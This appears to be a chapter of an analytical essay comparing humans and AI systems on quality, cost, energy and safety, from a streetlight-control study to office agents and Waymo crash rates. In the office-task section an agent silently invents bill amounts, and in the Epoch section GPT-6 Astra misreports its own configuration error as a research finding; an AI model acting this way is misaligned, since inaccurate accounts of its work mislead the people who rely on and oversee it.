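Nascimento and colleagues tested the algorithm's score against the average of each group of engineers. The eight with Internet of Things experience averaged 52.46, with a standard deviation of 10.91. A one-sample t-test divides the gap by its standard error:

t = (52.46 − 59.53) ÷ (10.91 ÷ √8) = −1.83

The six engineers without that experience averaged 32.61, with a standard deviation of 15.15, which gives t = −4.35. Using a significance threshold of 0.01, the researchers concluded that the algorithm beat inexperienced engineers, but they could not conclude that it beat experienced ones.

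For the first result, t = −1.83 with eight engineers gives a one-sided p-value of about 0.055. The result would therefore be significant at a confidence level of 94%, whereas according to the paper the level would have to be reduced to 85%. The result misses the researchers' own threshold but only narrowly misses the more common one of 0.05.

They then made a more serious mistake by treating this result as evidence that engineers can outperform machine learning. The experienced engineers scored seven points lower than the algorithm on average, with a 95% confidence interval from about 16 points lower to about 2 points higher. The data therefore fit either a large advantage for the algorithm or a small one for the engineers. The better evidence for the engineers is that three of the 14 scored 2 to 3 points higher than the algorithm. A city that can test all the designs before choosing should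 care much more about the best design than the average.

The paper calls the eight engineers experts, although three of them rated their experience as low. Those three averaged 56.83, and the three who rated theirs as high averaged 48.99. Some experience did seem to help, because seven of the eight produced a working design, compared with one of the other six.

Both tests also treat 59.53 as a fixed number, but it is the score from one training run. Evolutionary algorithms make random changes, so another run would produce different weights and perhaps a different score. If we treat the algorithm's design as one more entry alongside the engineers' 14, it ranks fourth out of 15, and an entry picked at random would rank at least that high 4 times in 15. Compared with only the six inexperienced engineers, it ranks second out of seven. An entry picked at random would rank at least that high 2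 times in 7, a probability of about 0.29, whereas the t-test for the same comparison gives a p-value of about 0.004.

This alternative is too pessimistic if different training runs all score about the same. Nascimento's later thesis, *Self-Configurable IoT Embedded Agents controlled by Neural Networks* (2019), provides weak evidence that they do. It describes controllers retrained for these lights in other set-ups. One network for all times of day averaged 59.39, and a system that switched between networks averaged 60.31. Even a difference of that size could matter, because replacing 59.53 with 60.31 would reduce the p-value for experienced engineers from 0.055 to about 0.04. Training the original network 20 or 30 times would have shown how much its score varies.

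### The unseen neighbourhood

For the reuse test, Nascimento and colleagues ran the same designs in a larger neighbourhood that neither the engineers nor the algorithm had seen. One walker had 30 seconds to complete one route. At night, only the algorithm's design and engineer 12's succeeded. The other 13 engineers' designs left the walker stranded, even with more time. The researchers then tested the two successful designs at the other times of day.

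| | Engineer 12 | Learning algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Trip time at night | 42.22% (19 seconds) | 61.11% (27.5 seconds) |
| Energy at night | 50.56% | 24.44% |
| Score at night | 54.43 | 53.55 |
| Trip time, day average | 38.14% | 46.29% |
| Energy, day average | 50.52% | 8.46% |
| Score, day average | 56.90 | 68.83 |

A design's performance in the first neighbourhood poorly predicted whether it would work in the second. Engineer 12's design worked in both, though it had the lowest score of the eight that worked in the first. The designs by engineers 3, 4 and 10 beat the algorithm in the first neighbourhood but failed in the second. Installing the winner of the first test across town would have left people without light.

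Engineer 12's lights used about half the maximum energy, both at night and over the whole day. The design seems to have kept many lamps lit whether or not anybody needed them, which wastes electricity but makes a walker less likely to reach a dark spot. The comparison lacked a control with every lamp always fully on and no signals. This control would use at most 91% of the maximum energy, so it would score at least 23 if the walker could get past the broken lamps, beating all 13 failed designs. Without it, we cannot tell whether the second neighbourhood was a hard test of design or mainly a test of willingness to leave the lights on.

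The algorithm used less than half as much energy as engineer 12 at night, but its walker arrived only 2.5 seconds before the simulation ended. On a slightly longer route, or with a different broken lamp, it might have failed too. Nascimento and Lucena had earlier reported that their controller worked in another neighbourhood with a different number of lights, so the researchers had some reason to expect success before the comparison.

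The researchers had planned a significance test for reuse but dropped it because no engineer beat the algorithm. They accepted the hypothesis that machine learning improves reuse. This conclusion is too confident, because an algorithm no better than a randomly chosen engineer would still have the best of the 15 designs for the new neighbourhood 1 time in 15. That calculation also covers only this neighbourhood and route.

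### How the weights choose the winner

At night, engineer 12 leads by less than a point. The engineer's walker is faster and the algorithm's lights use less energy, so the winner depends on how much each is worth. Let w be energy's share of the two penalty weights, leaving 1 − w for trip time. The engineer's lead is then

(61.11 − 42.22) × (1 − w) − (50.56 − 24.44) × w

which is zero when w is about 0.42. The study used 0.40. If the researchers had chosen weights of 0.55 and 0.45 instead of 0.6 and 0.4, the algorithm would have won the night as well. Over the whole day, the algorithm wins as long as energy's share is above about 0.16. Its lead over the day is therefore fairly robust, while the result at night is close to a tie that the weights happened to break.

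Reporting the range of weights over which a result holds takes one line, and it means readers don't have to trust the authors' choice of weights. Averaging over times of day also involves weights. Nascimento and colleagues weighted night, late afternoon and morning equally, although they put the night at 12 hours and the late afternoon at 3. They report that weighting by hours made little difference in the first neighbourhood.

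Another problem is that the failed designs' scores don't match their listed trip times. The paper lists a trip time of 100% for every failure at night in the second neighbourhood. Engineer 1's lights used 6.50% of the maximum energy, so the score should have been 0 − 60 − 2.6 = −62.6, but the printed score is −42.60. That score, the always-off score of −40 and ten other engineers' scores all fit the formula if the trip time is 66.7%, the value for a walker stuck for the full 30 seconds. The "100%" seems to mean "did not finish".

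The other two failures, engineers 8 and 10, have printed scores of about −60, which imply trip times of about 44 seconds in a 30-second simulation. Those figures may have come from longer runs. Scored like the others, both would be at about −41. The inconsistency does not change which designs worked, but it makes these two failures look much worse than the rest, even though all 13 walkers were equally stuck. It also hides that the always-off design beat all 13 failed designs at night, since those designs used energy without getting anyone to the end of the route.

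### What a stronger reuse test needs

The simplest improvement is to test the design in more neighbourhoods. If it works in every one of n randomly chosen neighbourhoods, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below 1 − 0.05^(1/n). That limit is 95% for one neighbourhood, which rules out almost nothing, 14% for 20 and about 5% for 59. A simulator can easily generate 59 neighbourhoods with different maps, routes, numbers of walkers and broken lamps. The researchers should choose the list before they see any results, and it should resemble the places where the design will be used.

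Results can vary widely from one new setting to the next. *ARC-AGI-3* reports a test of supporting software that researchers had developed on three of the benchmark's games. On one other game, the software raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1%. On another, the model scored 0% with or without it. Anyone who tested only one of these two games would have concluded either that the software transferred almost perfectly or that it was useless. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026) found less extreme variation in small language models trained by trial and error. Most of them also improved in environments they had not trained in, but usually by less than in their training environments, and the gains varied considerably between environments.

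A reuse test also needs a control in which the setting stays the same. *Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) presents 20 text games with hidden and often perverse rules. In one, stealing a colleague's lunch helps a player get promoted and working hard does not. In ten of the games, the characters or layout change from round to round while the rules stay the same. AI agents played these ten games in that changing version and in one that repeated the same situation every round. Claude Sonnet 5 improved by 4.90 points a round when the situation repeated and by 2.23 when it changed. Claude Opus 5, in the same software, improved by 4.10 and 3.51 points respectively. Sonnet 5 learned faster than Opus 5 when the situation repeated but had more trouble applying what it had learned to a new one. Results from the changing version alone would have made it look like a slow learner.

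The game logs contain possible examples of how this happens. In one run, Opus 5 worked out which traits made a boss react well and applied the rule to new bosses, while Sonnet 5 tested each new boss from scratch. A weaker model, GPT-5 Mini, had to serve a king dishes he would accept. It kept choosing the first item on the menu, even after the menu had changed and the king had refused some of its choices. We can't tell from scores alone whether the 13 failed streetlight designs similarly depended on an incidental feature of the first map. We might have been able to tell if the engineers had explained their rules as they wrote them. Liu, Warrier and colleagues (2026) used this approach in *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, asking 64 people to think aloud as they worked out how 25 unfamiliar games worked.

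Li and colleagues ran the unchanged version only with AI agents, so their study cannot show whether people or machines lose more when the setting changes. It does compare their overall scores. Between 21 and 30 college students played each game, without AI tools or code. The average student's best round scored 43.6, while Opus 5 running in Claude Code scored 81.8, averaged over three runs per game. The best student on each game scored 84.3, but this figure combines the results of different students, and no single student achieved it. Picking out the three engineers who beat the algorithm in the first neighbourhood overstates human performance in the same way, unless the organisation can try many designs and keep the best.

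People who do the task themselves also learn during the test. *SIMA 2* (2025), which describes an AI agent that plays video games, reports that new players understand a game well enough after two or three tasks that they are no longer beginners, so it compares the agent with people's first attempts. To measure how people cope with unfamiliar settings, a study with 59 settings would need new participants for each one, or at least a random order. The streetlight study avoided this problem because the engineers' tables could not learn.

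Finally, the researchers have to decide whether anybody may revise the solution. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) separates zero-shot transfer, in which a system moves to a new environment with no further training, from few-shot adaptation, in which it first gets some examples from that environment. The streetlight study tested only zero-shot transfer, which is the right test for thousands of lights that nobody will reprogram. But an engineer who saw a walker stop at a dark corner might be able to correct the table in an hour, and the evolutionary algorithm could train again on the new map. If a city expects to make such changes, it should let both the engineers and the algorithm revise their designs, then compare the results and what each revision cost.

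## Comparing quality, time, money and energy

The streetlight study scored finished designs but left out the resources used to produce them. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2025) compares time and cost as well as results, using recordings of people and AI agents (language models that operate a computer on their own) doing the same office tasks.

### Workers and agents on 16 office tasks

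For each of 16 tasks, Wang and colleagues hired three freelancers who already did related work for a living, 48 people in all. Four agent set-ups also attempted every task: ChatGPT Agent, Manus, and the open-source agent OpenHands, tested with GPT-4o and separately with Claude Sonnet 4. The tasks covered data analysis, engineering, computation, writing and design, and included checking expense claims, turning stock prices into slides and designing a company's web page. The researchers estimate that these five skills cover 71.9% of the daily tasks in 287 American occupations that use computers. They left out communication and decision-making, so the tasks are more like work a company might send to a contractor than a whole job.

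A raw recording is a list of clicks, keystrokes and screenshots. Two people who do the same thing can produce very different lists, so the researchers converted each recording into a workflow, a sequence of steps with a goal for each:

1. Software merged consecutive keystrokes and scrolls, which cut the average human recording from 5,831 actions to 981.
2. It compared each screenshot with the next, pixel by pixel, and started a new segment when the picture changed sharply, as when somebody switches from a browser to a spreadsheet.
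3. A language model joined neighbouring segments that belonged together and wrote a goal for each step, then combined small goals into larger ones.
4. To compare two workers, a language model matched their steps and the researchers corrected the matches by hand.

Across all pairs of people and agents, about 75% of the large steps matched. The figure was about 84% when the agent reached the end of the task and the person used no AI. People and agents therefore followed similar plans, but people used programs such as Excel, PowerPoint and Figma, while agents wrote code for almost everything, including logos. Within each large step, agents matched 34.9% of the smaller steps taken by people who programmed and 7.1% of those taken by people who didn't.

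A matching workflow is weak evidence of good work, because the goals the language model wrote often just restated the instructions. An agent that invented the contents of five receipts could still have a step labelled as extracting data from receipts.

### Quality, speed and pay

Programs checked the work at several points in each task, and the agents' success rates were 32.5–49.5% lower than people's. Agents did best on steps that a short program can do reliably, such as cleaning a spreadsheet, and worst on steps that require looking at something. The failures differed by skill:

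- **Computation:** Agents struggled to read scanned bills. One made up plausible amounts, put them in a spreadsheet and did not mention that it had done so.
- **Writing:** An agent that had trouble reading the company reports it had received searched the web for other copies. This might do no harm with public reports, but it would not work with a company's private files.
- **Design:** Every agent's web page suited only laptops, while two of the three people made pages that also worked on phones and tablets.
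- **Engineering:** OpenHands, which its developers built mainly for coding, did better than ChatGPT Agent and Manus.

On tasks that both agents and people completed successfully, agents took 88.3% less time. The paper also gives 96.6% as the top of the range, but that figure is the reduction in the number of actions, and an agent can type an entire file in one action.

The agents were also much cheaper than the freelancers, who charged an average of $24.79 per task. OpenHands averaged $0.94 with GPT-4o (96.2% less) and $2.39 with Claude Sonnet 4 (90.4% less). These two averages include tasks the agent failed and exclude the time people spend checking its work.

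### Using AI for a step or for the whole task

The freelancers could use any software they liked, and 24.5% of their workflows involved AI. The human arm therefore included some work done with AI, but the researchers could also compare two ways of using it. People who used AI to assist with particular steps, such as asking ChatGPT for design ideas, worked 24.3% faster than people who used none, while people who used it to automate the whole task worked 17.7% slower.

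The workflows suggest why. When people used AI for assistance, 76.8% of their steps matched those of people working without AI, compared with only 40.3% when they used it for automation. The match was lower with automation because people spent their time reviewing and debugging the AI's output. Finding and correcting its mistakes often took longer than doing the task by hand.

The 17.7% slowdown is a fragile result. About 12 of the 48 workflows involved AI, and three-quarters of those used it to assist, so the figure is based on about three workflows. The freelancers also chose how to use AI. Wang and colleagues suspect that people with less expertise were more likely to hand over the whole task, and those people might have been slow without AI too. An employer who wants to know whether automation slows its staff would need to assign the methods at random.

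The researchers also deliberately divided a task between a person and an agent. Manus had failed at a data analysis because it got stuck finding the files. When a person collected the files first, the agent produced a correct spreadsheet and finished the analysis 68.7% faster than the person working alone. The researchers picked a task where the agent was stuck at a step that people find easy, so the time saved on typical work could be much smaller.

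### An early comparison: ChatGPT-4 in a programming contest

Employers also care how well the finished product runs. *Comparing Software Developers with ChatGPT* (Nascimento, Alencar and Cowan, 2023) tested ChatGPT-4 on four problems from a contest on LeetCode, a site where programmers practise for job interviews. It compared the running time and memory use of ChatGPT-4's programs with those of programs by 42 human programmers.

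On the easy problem and the two medium ones, ChatGPT's programs ran faster than 69–78% of all solutions on the site. On the hard problem, none of the more than 50 programs it produced passed every test. The best passed 505 of 514 tests and was too slow on the largest inputs. Of the 17,137 people who entered the contest, 700 solved all four problems.

Nascimento and colleagues concluded that ChatGPT-4 wrote faster programs than novices on the easy and medium problems, but they found no good evidence that it beat experienced contestants. The evidence for the first conclusion is also weak. ChatGPT wrote two working programs for the easy problem, which ran in 47 and 62 milliseconds, while the novices' programs averaged 54. The researchers used the faster program in their test, and ChatGPT would have lost with the slower one. On one of the medium problems, the t-statistic of −2.61 just missed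 the researchers' threshold of −2.62.

These results come from a 2023 model and are now out of date, but the problem with the easy question can arise with any model. If a model produces several answers, researchers need to decide in advance which one counts.

### Professional work in late 2026

Newer comparisons use tasks that resemble paid work. Their figures for human performance are obtained in different ways, so a score on one cannot be converted into a score on another.

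OpenAI's GDPval has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in nine sectors of the economy (Arora, 2025, *GDPVAL*). Work by professionals in each occupation serves as the human baseline. Graders compare a professional's work with a model's and judge which is better. The model's score is the share of comparisons it wins or ties. Arora discusses a score of 70.9% from December 2025, and the top model scores roughly 74% in the benchmark's updated results.

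A score of 74% means that graders preferred the professional's version 26% of the time. The score doesn't measure how much of the model's work an employer could use, because both versions of a document may be good enough, or neither may be. It also doesn't show how bad the model's worst work is, which matters a great deal if one serious error can lose a client.

Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, rates them on its adaptation of GDPval using Elo, a chess system that turns wins and losses into ratings. In September it reported that GPT-6 Astra was about 45 points below the older GPT-5.6 Sol, which under the usual Elo formula means Sol would win about 56% of comparisons between them. But Astra needed only 24 turns per task, compared with 45 for Sol, so it might still be better value. Neither measure compares the models with a professional.

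One task that Artificial Analysis publishes is to make a band's stage plot, with labels for each musician's microphone and monitor speaker and numbered lists of inputs and outputs. Graders might reasonably prefer a clear, attractive plot even if it has one speaker in the wrong place, but the sound crew might not.

The evaluation group METR measures tasks by how long they take people. It times skilled people on each task, then fits a curve to show how a model's success rate falls as the human time rises. A simple version is

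success rate = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^b)

where t is the time a person needs, h is the model's time horizon (the task length at which it succeeds half the time) and b sets how steeply success falls. If h is 8 hours and b is 1, the model succeeds on 50% of 8-hour tasks, 80% of 2-hour tasks and 89% of 1-hour tasks. An employer who needs 80% reliability should therefore pay more attention to the 2 hours than to the 8. Both figures are human working times, and the model may take much more or less time itself.

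The title of METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), goes on to warn that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". One likely reason is the cost of timing humans. Timing three people on a week-long task at $100 an hour costs $12,000, and fitting a curve requires many tasks.

The research institute Epoch AI tested models on its own employees' work. The 11 tasks included designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Epoch graded the models against the requirements it would apply to an employee, with 100% meaning that it could safely automate the task. The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). In November, Hong tested six models,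 including the newer Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, and again none met the standard (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra...*, Hong, 2026).

A score of 65% could still mean that none of the work is usable as it stands. According to Hong and colleagues, Epoch would have rejected each of these results or sent it back for revision if a person had submitted it. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set other models' output limit too low, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models. A supervisor who read only the conclusions could easily have missed the mistake.

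Epoch's 100% is a standard, not a measured human baseline. Its own employees might also miss some requirements if graded blind. The choice of tasks also lowers the average. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. If a benchmark drops tasks once models can do them, its average will understate how much of the work is ready to automate.

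### Cost per accepted result

None of these scores gives the cost of a usable result. If somebody checks each attempt and rejects the bad ones, that cost is

(attempt cost + checking cost) ÷ acceptance rate + cost of errors that pass the check

When the checker accepts 60% of attempts, each accepted result takes an average of 1 ÷ 0.6 = 1.67 attempts, and every attempt and every check costs money. The last term is the share of accepted results that are wrong, multiplied by the average cost of an error. The same formula applies to people, whose work may also need checking.

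Suppose a company needs to copy figures from batches of scanned bills into a spreadsheet. The numbers in this example are invented, but the costs per attempt are close to those in the study of freelancers and agents.

| | Person | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Attempt | $25 | $1 |
| Check | $2 | $20 |
| Acceptance rate | 95% | 60% |
| Attempts and checks per accepted result | $28.42 | $35.00 |
| Accepted results that are wrong | 1% | 3% |
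| Cost of those errors, at $100 each | $1.00 | $3.00 |
| **Cost per accepted result** | **$29.42** | **$38.00** |

The machine costs more per result than the human, even though its attempts are 25 times cheaper. Even if its attempts were free, each result would cost $36.33, which is still more than the human's. Checking the machine's work is expensive because it may put invented figures in a neat, plausible spreadsheet, so the checker has to compare every number with the original bill. A quick look may be enough to check the work of an experienced bookkeeper who says when a bill is illegible.

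To match the person, the machine would need checks that cost less than about $15 or an acceptance rate of about 80%. A company could also check the machine's work less carefully. If a quick $2 check accepts 90% of attempts, including all the good ones, about 35% of the accepted results will be wrong. Attempts and checks would cost $3.33 per result and errors would cost $35.33, for a total of $38.67, which is slightly more than with careful checking.

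The answer changes if each error costs $20 instead of $100, because the machine with a quick check then costs about $10 per result and the person about $29. The same machine doing the same task can therefore be a good choice for rough internal estimates but a bad one for customer invoices.

The formula assumes that a rejected attempt is worth repeating, but machines fail on some cases every time, as with the hard LeetCode problem in 2023. If the company gives each rejected batch to the person, the cost in the original example is $21 for the machine's attempt and its check, $1.80 for errors and 40% of the person's $29.42. The total is $34.57, so trying the machine first still costs more than using the person from the start.

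The acceptance rate has to come from somebody deciding whether to use real results. Neither Epoch's 65% nor GDPval's 74% is such a rate. Putting Epoch's figure into the formula would mean assuming that 65% of the results were ready to use, when none were. If people repair the machine's work instead of rejecting it, the calculation should also include the cost of the repairs.

Time works the same way. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that in simulations on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, Astra scored 72.6% at roughly 40 minutes per task and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes. If we treat the scores as success rates and assume that failed tasks take as long as successful ones, Astra needs about 55 minutes per success and Sol about 114, not including time spent checking the work.

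### How quickly cost comparisons date

The price of AI at a given level of performance is falling fast. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) looked for the cheapest way to reach particular scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games, and found that the cost fell by about 47% per quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science for about $0.30 per question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna could do the same for $0.0004 per question.

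If costs fall 13-fold a year, a machine that costs ten times as much as a person today will cost the same in about 11 months. But Roodman and Bye found that the rate slows, with the cost of a given score falling 75-fold a year at first and only 4.7-fold two years later. At the slower rate, reaching the same cost would take about 18 months. The rate also varies by benchmark. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites work by Erol and colleagues in which "cost-of-pass", the expected cost of a correct answer, fell 24.5-fold a year on one set of mathematics problems and 3.23-fold on another.

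The cost of checking a machine's work does not fall as fast as the price of its attempts. If the price of an attempt in the bill-copying example fell 13-fold, from $1 to 8 cents, the cost per accepted result would fall only from $38.00 to about $36.46. If the company instead spent the same $1 on a better model and the acceptance rate rose to 90%, the cost would fall to $26.33 and the machine would be cheaper than the person. For work that needs careful checking, a company should repeat the comparison when a more reliable model appears, even if prices have not changed.

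The best models can also be expensive. *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 cost an average of $26.54 and took 45 minutes per benchmark task, as measured by Artificial Analysis. That price is slightly more than the freelancers charged in 2025. Because the tasks were different, the figures do not show whether Fable 5.2 is cheaper than a person, but they do show that AI does not always cost 90% less. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) observes that Fable 5.2 is already too expensive to be worth using for many tasks.

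A useful cost comparison gives the date, the model, its settings and the price, and lists the cost of attempting the task separately from the cost of checking the result. Readers can then replace outdated numbers without repeating the whole study.

### What to count as energy use

A company gets an invoice for an AI model or a freelancer, but no invoice lists all the energy used for a single task. Researchers have to decide which energy use to include, and this decision can change the answer more than any measurement. In the streetlight study, for example, the energy figure covered only the lamps and radios, not the computing that produced the algorithm's design.

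For a machine, the narrowest measure is the electricity that the chips use to answer a query. A wider one adds cooling and idle equipment, and a still wider one adds a share of training:

energy per task = energy to run the task + training energy ÷ number of tasks the model ever does

Suppose training a model uses 10 gigawatt-hours. Each task's share of that energy is 1 watt-hour if the model does 10 billion tasks, and 10 watt-hours if it does only 1 billion. Nobody knows the final number of tasks while the model is still in use. Somebody deciding whether to send one more task to an existing model could reasonably ignore the training energy, because it has already been used. A government that expects demand for AI to lead companies to train more models should include it.

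For a person, the narrowest measure is the electricity their computer uses during the task. A wider one adds a share of the office and commute. The widest counts a share of everything in the person's life that causes emissions, including food, heating and holidays.

Total energy use doesn't help with this comparison unless we also know how much work was done. Nascimento and colleagues repeat an estimate that ChatGPT used as much electricity as 175,000 people in Denmark. Without the number of tasks, we can't work out from that estimate whether a person or ChatGPT uses less energy to write a page.

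### Carbon emissions from writing and illustration

In *The Carbon Emissions of Writing and Illustrating Are Lower for AI than for Humans*, Tomlinson, Black and colleagues (2024) estimated that AI emitted 130 to 1,500 times less carbon dioxide equivalent than a person per page of text, and 310 to 2,900 times less per illustration. For AI, they counted the emissions from running the model and a share of those from training it.

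They used the widest measure for people. They assumed that a writer produces 300 words an hour, so a 250-word page takes 50 minutes, and assigned the page 50 minutes' worth of the writer's annual emissions. That came to about 1,400 grams for a resident of the United States and 180 grams for a resident of India. An Indian and an American who wrote the same page at the same speed on the same laptop would therefore get very different scores, because people in the two countries live differently.

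People's emissions continue when a machine does their work. If AI writes a page, the writer still eats, heats a home and travels, so the AI's emissions are added to the American's 1,400 grams. Someone deciding whether to automate needs to know how emissions would change, and should leave out most of the 1,400 grams. The full figure may still be a fair estimate of how much of the world's emissions to attribute to a page of human writing.

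The laptop is a better baseline. Tomlinson and colleagues estimate that it emits 27 grams per page, assuming it draws 75 watts. Their ratios imply that AI emits roughly 1 to 1.4 grams per page, so AI still emits less, but by a factor of about 20 to 30 instead of up to 1,500. Even this smaller saving requires somebody to switch the laptop off. If the writer uses the 50 minutes for other work on the same laptop, the company gets more done but emissions rise slightly.

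Human checking and increased output reduce the advantage further. Ten minutes spent checking the AI's page on the laptop adds about 5 grams of emissions, several times what the AI emitted. If text becomes so cheap that the company produces 30 pages where it used to produce one, the emissions saving disappears.

### Energy in programming

In programming, a model may need many attempts to produce code that passes tests, so the assumption that one query produces one finished page does not apply. The formula for cost per accepted result also works for energy, with watt-hours in place of dollars. On the hard LeetCode problem, ChatGPT-4 generated more than 50 programs, none of which worked, so its energy per accepted result had no finite value.

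Suppose a programmer takes four hours to write a program on a 75-watt laptop, which uses 300 watt-hours. If each attempt by a model takes 3 watt-hours, the model uses less energy as long as it succeeds in fewer than 100 attempts. But an agent might work for 45 minutes, as Fable 5.2 did on the average benchmark task. If its share of the data centre's hardware drew 1,000 watts throughout, it would use 750 watt-hours, more than the programmer's laptop. At 100 watts, it would use only 75 watt-hours. The price and running time aren't enough to tell which figure is closer to the actual power draw.

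For software that runs often, the energy used to write it may hardly matter. ChatGPT's two solutions to the easy problem differed in running time by 15 milliseconds. On a processor that draws 100 watts, a billion runs of the slower program would use about 417 kilowatt-hours more than the faster one. That is well over 1,000 times what the programmer's laptop used in four hours. A company that wants to save energy should therefore choose whichever of the two, human or machine, writes more efficient code.

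## Comparing safety

Every task uses money, time and energy, so a few dozen tasks are enough for a rough comparison of how much of each a human and a machine use. Serious harm is harder to compare because it is rare. In 2013, traffic crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. A car with ten times that death rate would still complete more than 99.9999% of its miles without a death, and nobody could distinguish it from a good driver by a test drive of a few thousand miles.

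Crashes also vary widely in severity. A scraped bumper and a dead pedestrian each count as one crash, but scraped bumpers are far more common, so the total mostly reflects minor damage. Researchers therefore need to report the worst outcomes separately. The streetlight study defined safety as enough light to finish a walk, which avoided these difficulties, but few real tasks allow such a definition.

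### Events and exposure

Safety comparisons use rates:

rate = number of events ÷ exposure

Exposure is the amount of activity that could have led to harm, such as miles driven or operations performed. Since 2021, the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, has required companies to report crashes of automated vehicles under its Standing General Order, but not the miles those vehicles drive. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) points out that crash counts alone cannot show which system is safer, because a system that drives more miles has more opportunities to crash.

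*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), counted 89 crashes of Waymo cars and 50 of Cruise cars that a person would probably or possibly have reported to the police. Both companies ran driverless taxis, but only Waymo published its driverless mileage, so the researchers could not calculate a crash rate for Cruise.

Human and machine crash rates also need to use the same unit. A collision between two cars is one crash but two crashed vehicles. According to Waymo, US police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles in 2022, or 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A robotaxi company counts each of its own vehicles that crashes, so its rate should be compared with 3.3. A fleet that crashed exactly as often as human drivers would look almost 80% more dangerous if its rate were compared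 with 1.9.

Miles are not always the best measure of exposure, because a driverless taxi also travels empty between passengers. If it drives two miles for every mile a private car would have driven, a crash rate 80% lower per mile is only 60% lower per trip.

### The rule of three

Suppose a machine completes n miles without a death. If its true rate is r deaths per mile, the probability of such a clean record is (1 − r)^n, which is very close to e^(−rn) when r is small. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance of happening:

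e^(−rn) = 0.05, so rn = −ln 0.05 ≈ 3, and r ≈ 3 ÷ n

This is the rule of three, and it works for any unit of exposure. For example, a surgical robot that has performed 300 operations without a death could still have a death rate of up to 1%.

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, applies this calculation to driverless cars. To show with 95% confidence that a car's death rate is no higher than 1.09 per 100 million miles, a company needs 3 ÷ 0.0000000109, or about 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to drive that far.

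The requirement of 275 million miles assumes no deaths, and a single death raises it to about 435 million. A safer car could also fail the test by bad luck, since one with a death rate 20% lower than human drivers' has only a 9% chance of completing 275 million miles without a death, and one with a rate 80% lower has a 55% chance. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a company would need about 11 billion miles for an 80% chance of detecting a 20% improvement. They concluded that test-driving alone could not establish safety before cars went on sale. Waymo has since driven most of its miles carrying paying passengers, so much of the evidence arrived after the decision to deploy.

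The human benchmark also changes. It fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, and *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts it at 1.34 in 2022. When people drive worse, the test becomes easier to pass because the minimum distance falls. At the 2022 rate, it is about 224 million miles.

### Matching the crashes

By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo compares their crash rates with those of human drivers in the same areas. Teoh and colleagues did so independently for 2021 to 2024, using about 50 million driverless miles and 222 billion miles driven by people. Both comparisons exclude freeways, where Waymo has driven few miles without a driver.

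Crash rates are hard to compare mainly because companies report far more of their crashes than people do. Until 2025, the federal rule required companies to report even contact that caused almost no damage. In 41% of Waymo's reported collisions, each vehicle's speed changed by less than 1 mile per hour. By contrast, NHTSA estimates that people fail to report 60% of property-damage crashes and 32% of injury crashes to the police.

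To correct for this, Waymo raised the human injury rate to allow for the missing 32%, while Teoh and colleagues removed minor crashes from the machine's count. They read 736 crash reports, judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police about each crash, and kept 159 (22%), including those they marked "maybe".

Another solution is to count only outcomes that people nearly always report, such as airbag deployments and serious injuries. Towing is a misleading measure because companies tow any automated car that cannot resume driving by itself, even after light damage. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) found 791 crashes after which only the automated vehicle needed a tow, and 159 in which the other party's vehicle did.

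### The crash reductions

The table compares Waymo's crashes with the number that human drivers would have had over the same distance. Waymo shows its confidence intervals only in graphs, so those in the table are calculated from its approximate crash counts, treating the human rate as exact.

| Outcome | Analysis | Waymo crashes | Expected with human drivers | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
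| Reportable to police | Teoh and colleagues | 64 | 203 | 68% (60–75%) |
| Non-fatal injury | Teoh and colleagues | 14 | 74 | 81% (68–89%) |
| Any injury | Waymo | 183 | 1,024 | 82% (79–85%) |
| Any airbag deployment | Waymo | 80 | 437 | 82% (77–85%) |
| Serious injury or death | Waymo | 3 | 58 | 95% (85–99%) |

These intervals account for chance but not for errors in the benchmark. The correction for unreported injuries has only a moderate effect. Without it, Waymo's 82% reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%.

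Location can matter much more. In San Francisco, Waymo's human benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues' is 1.27. Waymo's benchmark includes a correction for unreported crashes, which explains a factor of about 1.5. Much of the remaining factor of 3.6 probably comes from the choice of streets. Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area, whereas Waymo gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, and people crash more often in dense districts. Waymo's own San Francisco rate of 0.67 is 90% lower than its human benchmark, but 64% lower than Teoh and colleagues' benchmark after the same correction for unreported crashes.

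Waymo's weighting is fairer in principle than a region-wide rate, which includes quiet suburbs, and the company publishes the data others need to repeat the calculation. But the weighting cannot adjust for time of day, because the human mileage figures are annual averages.

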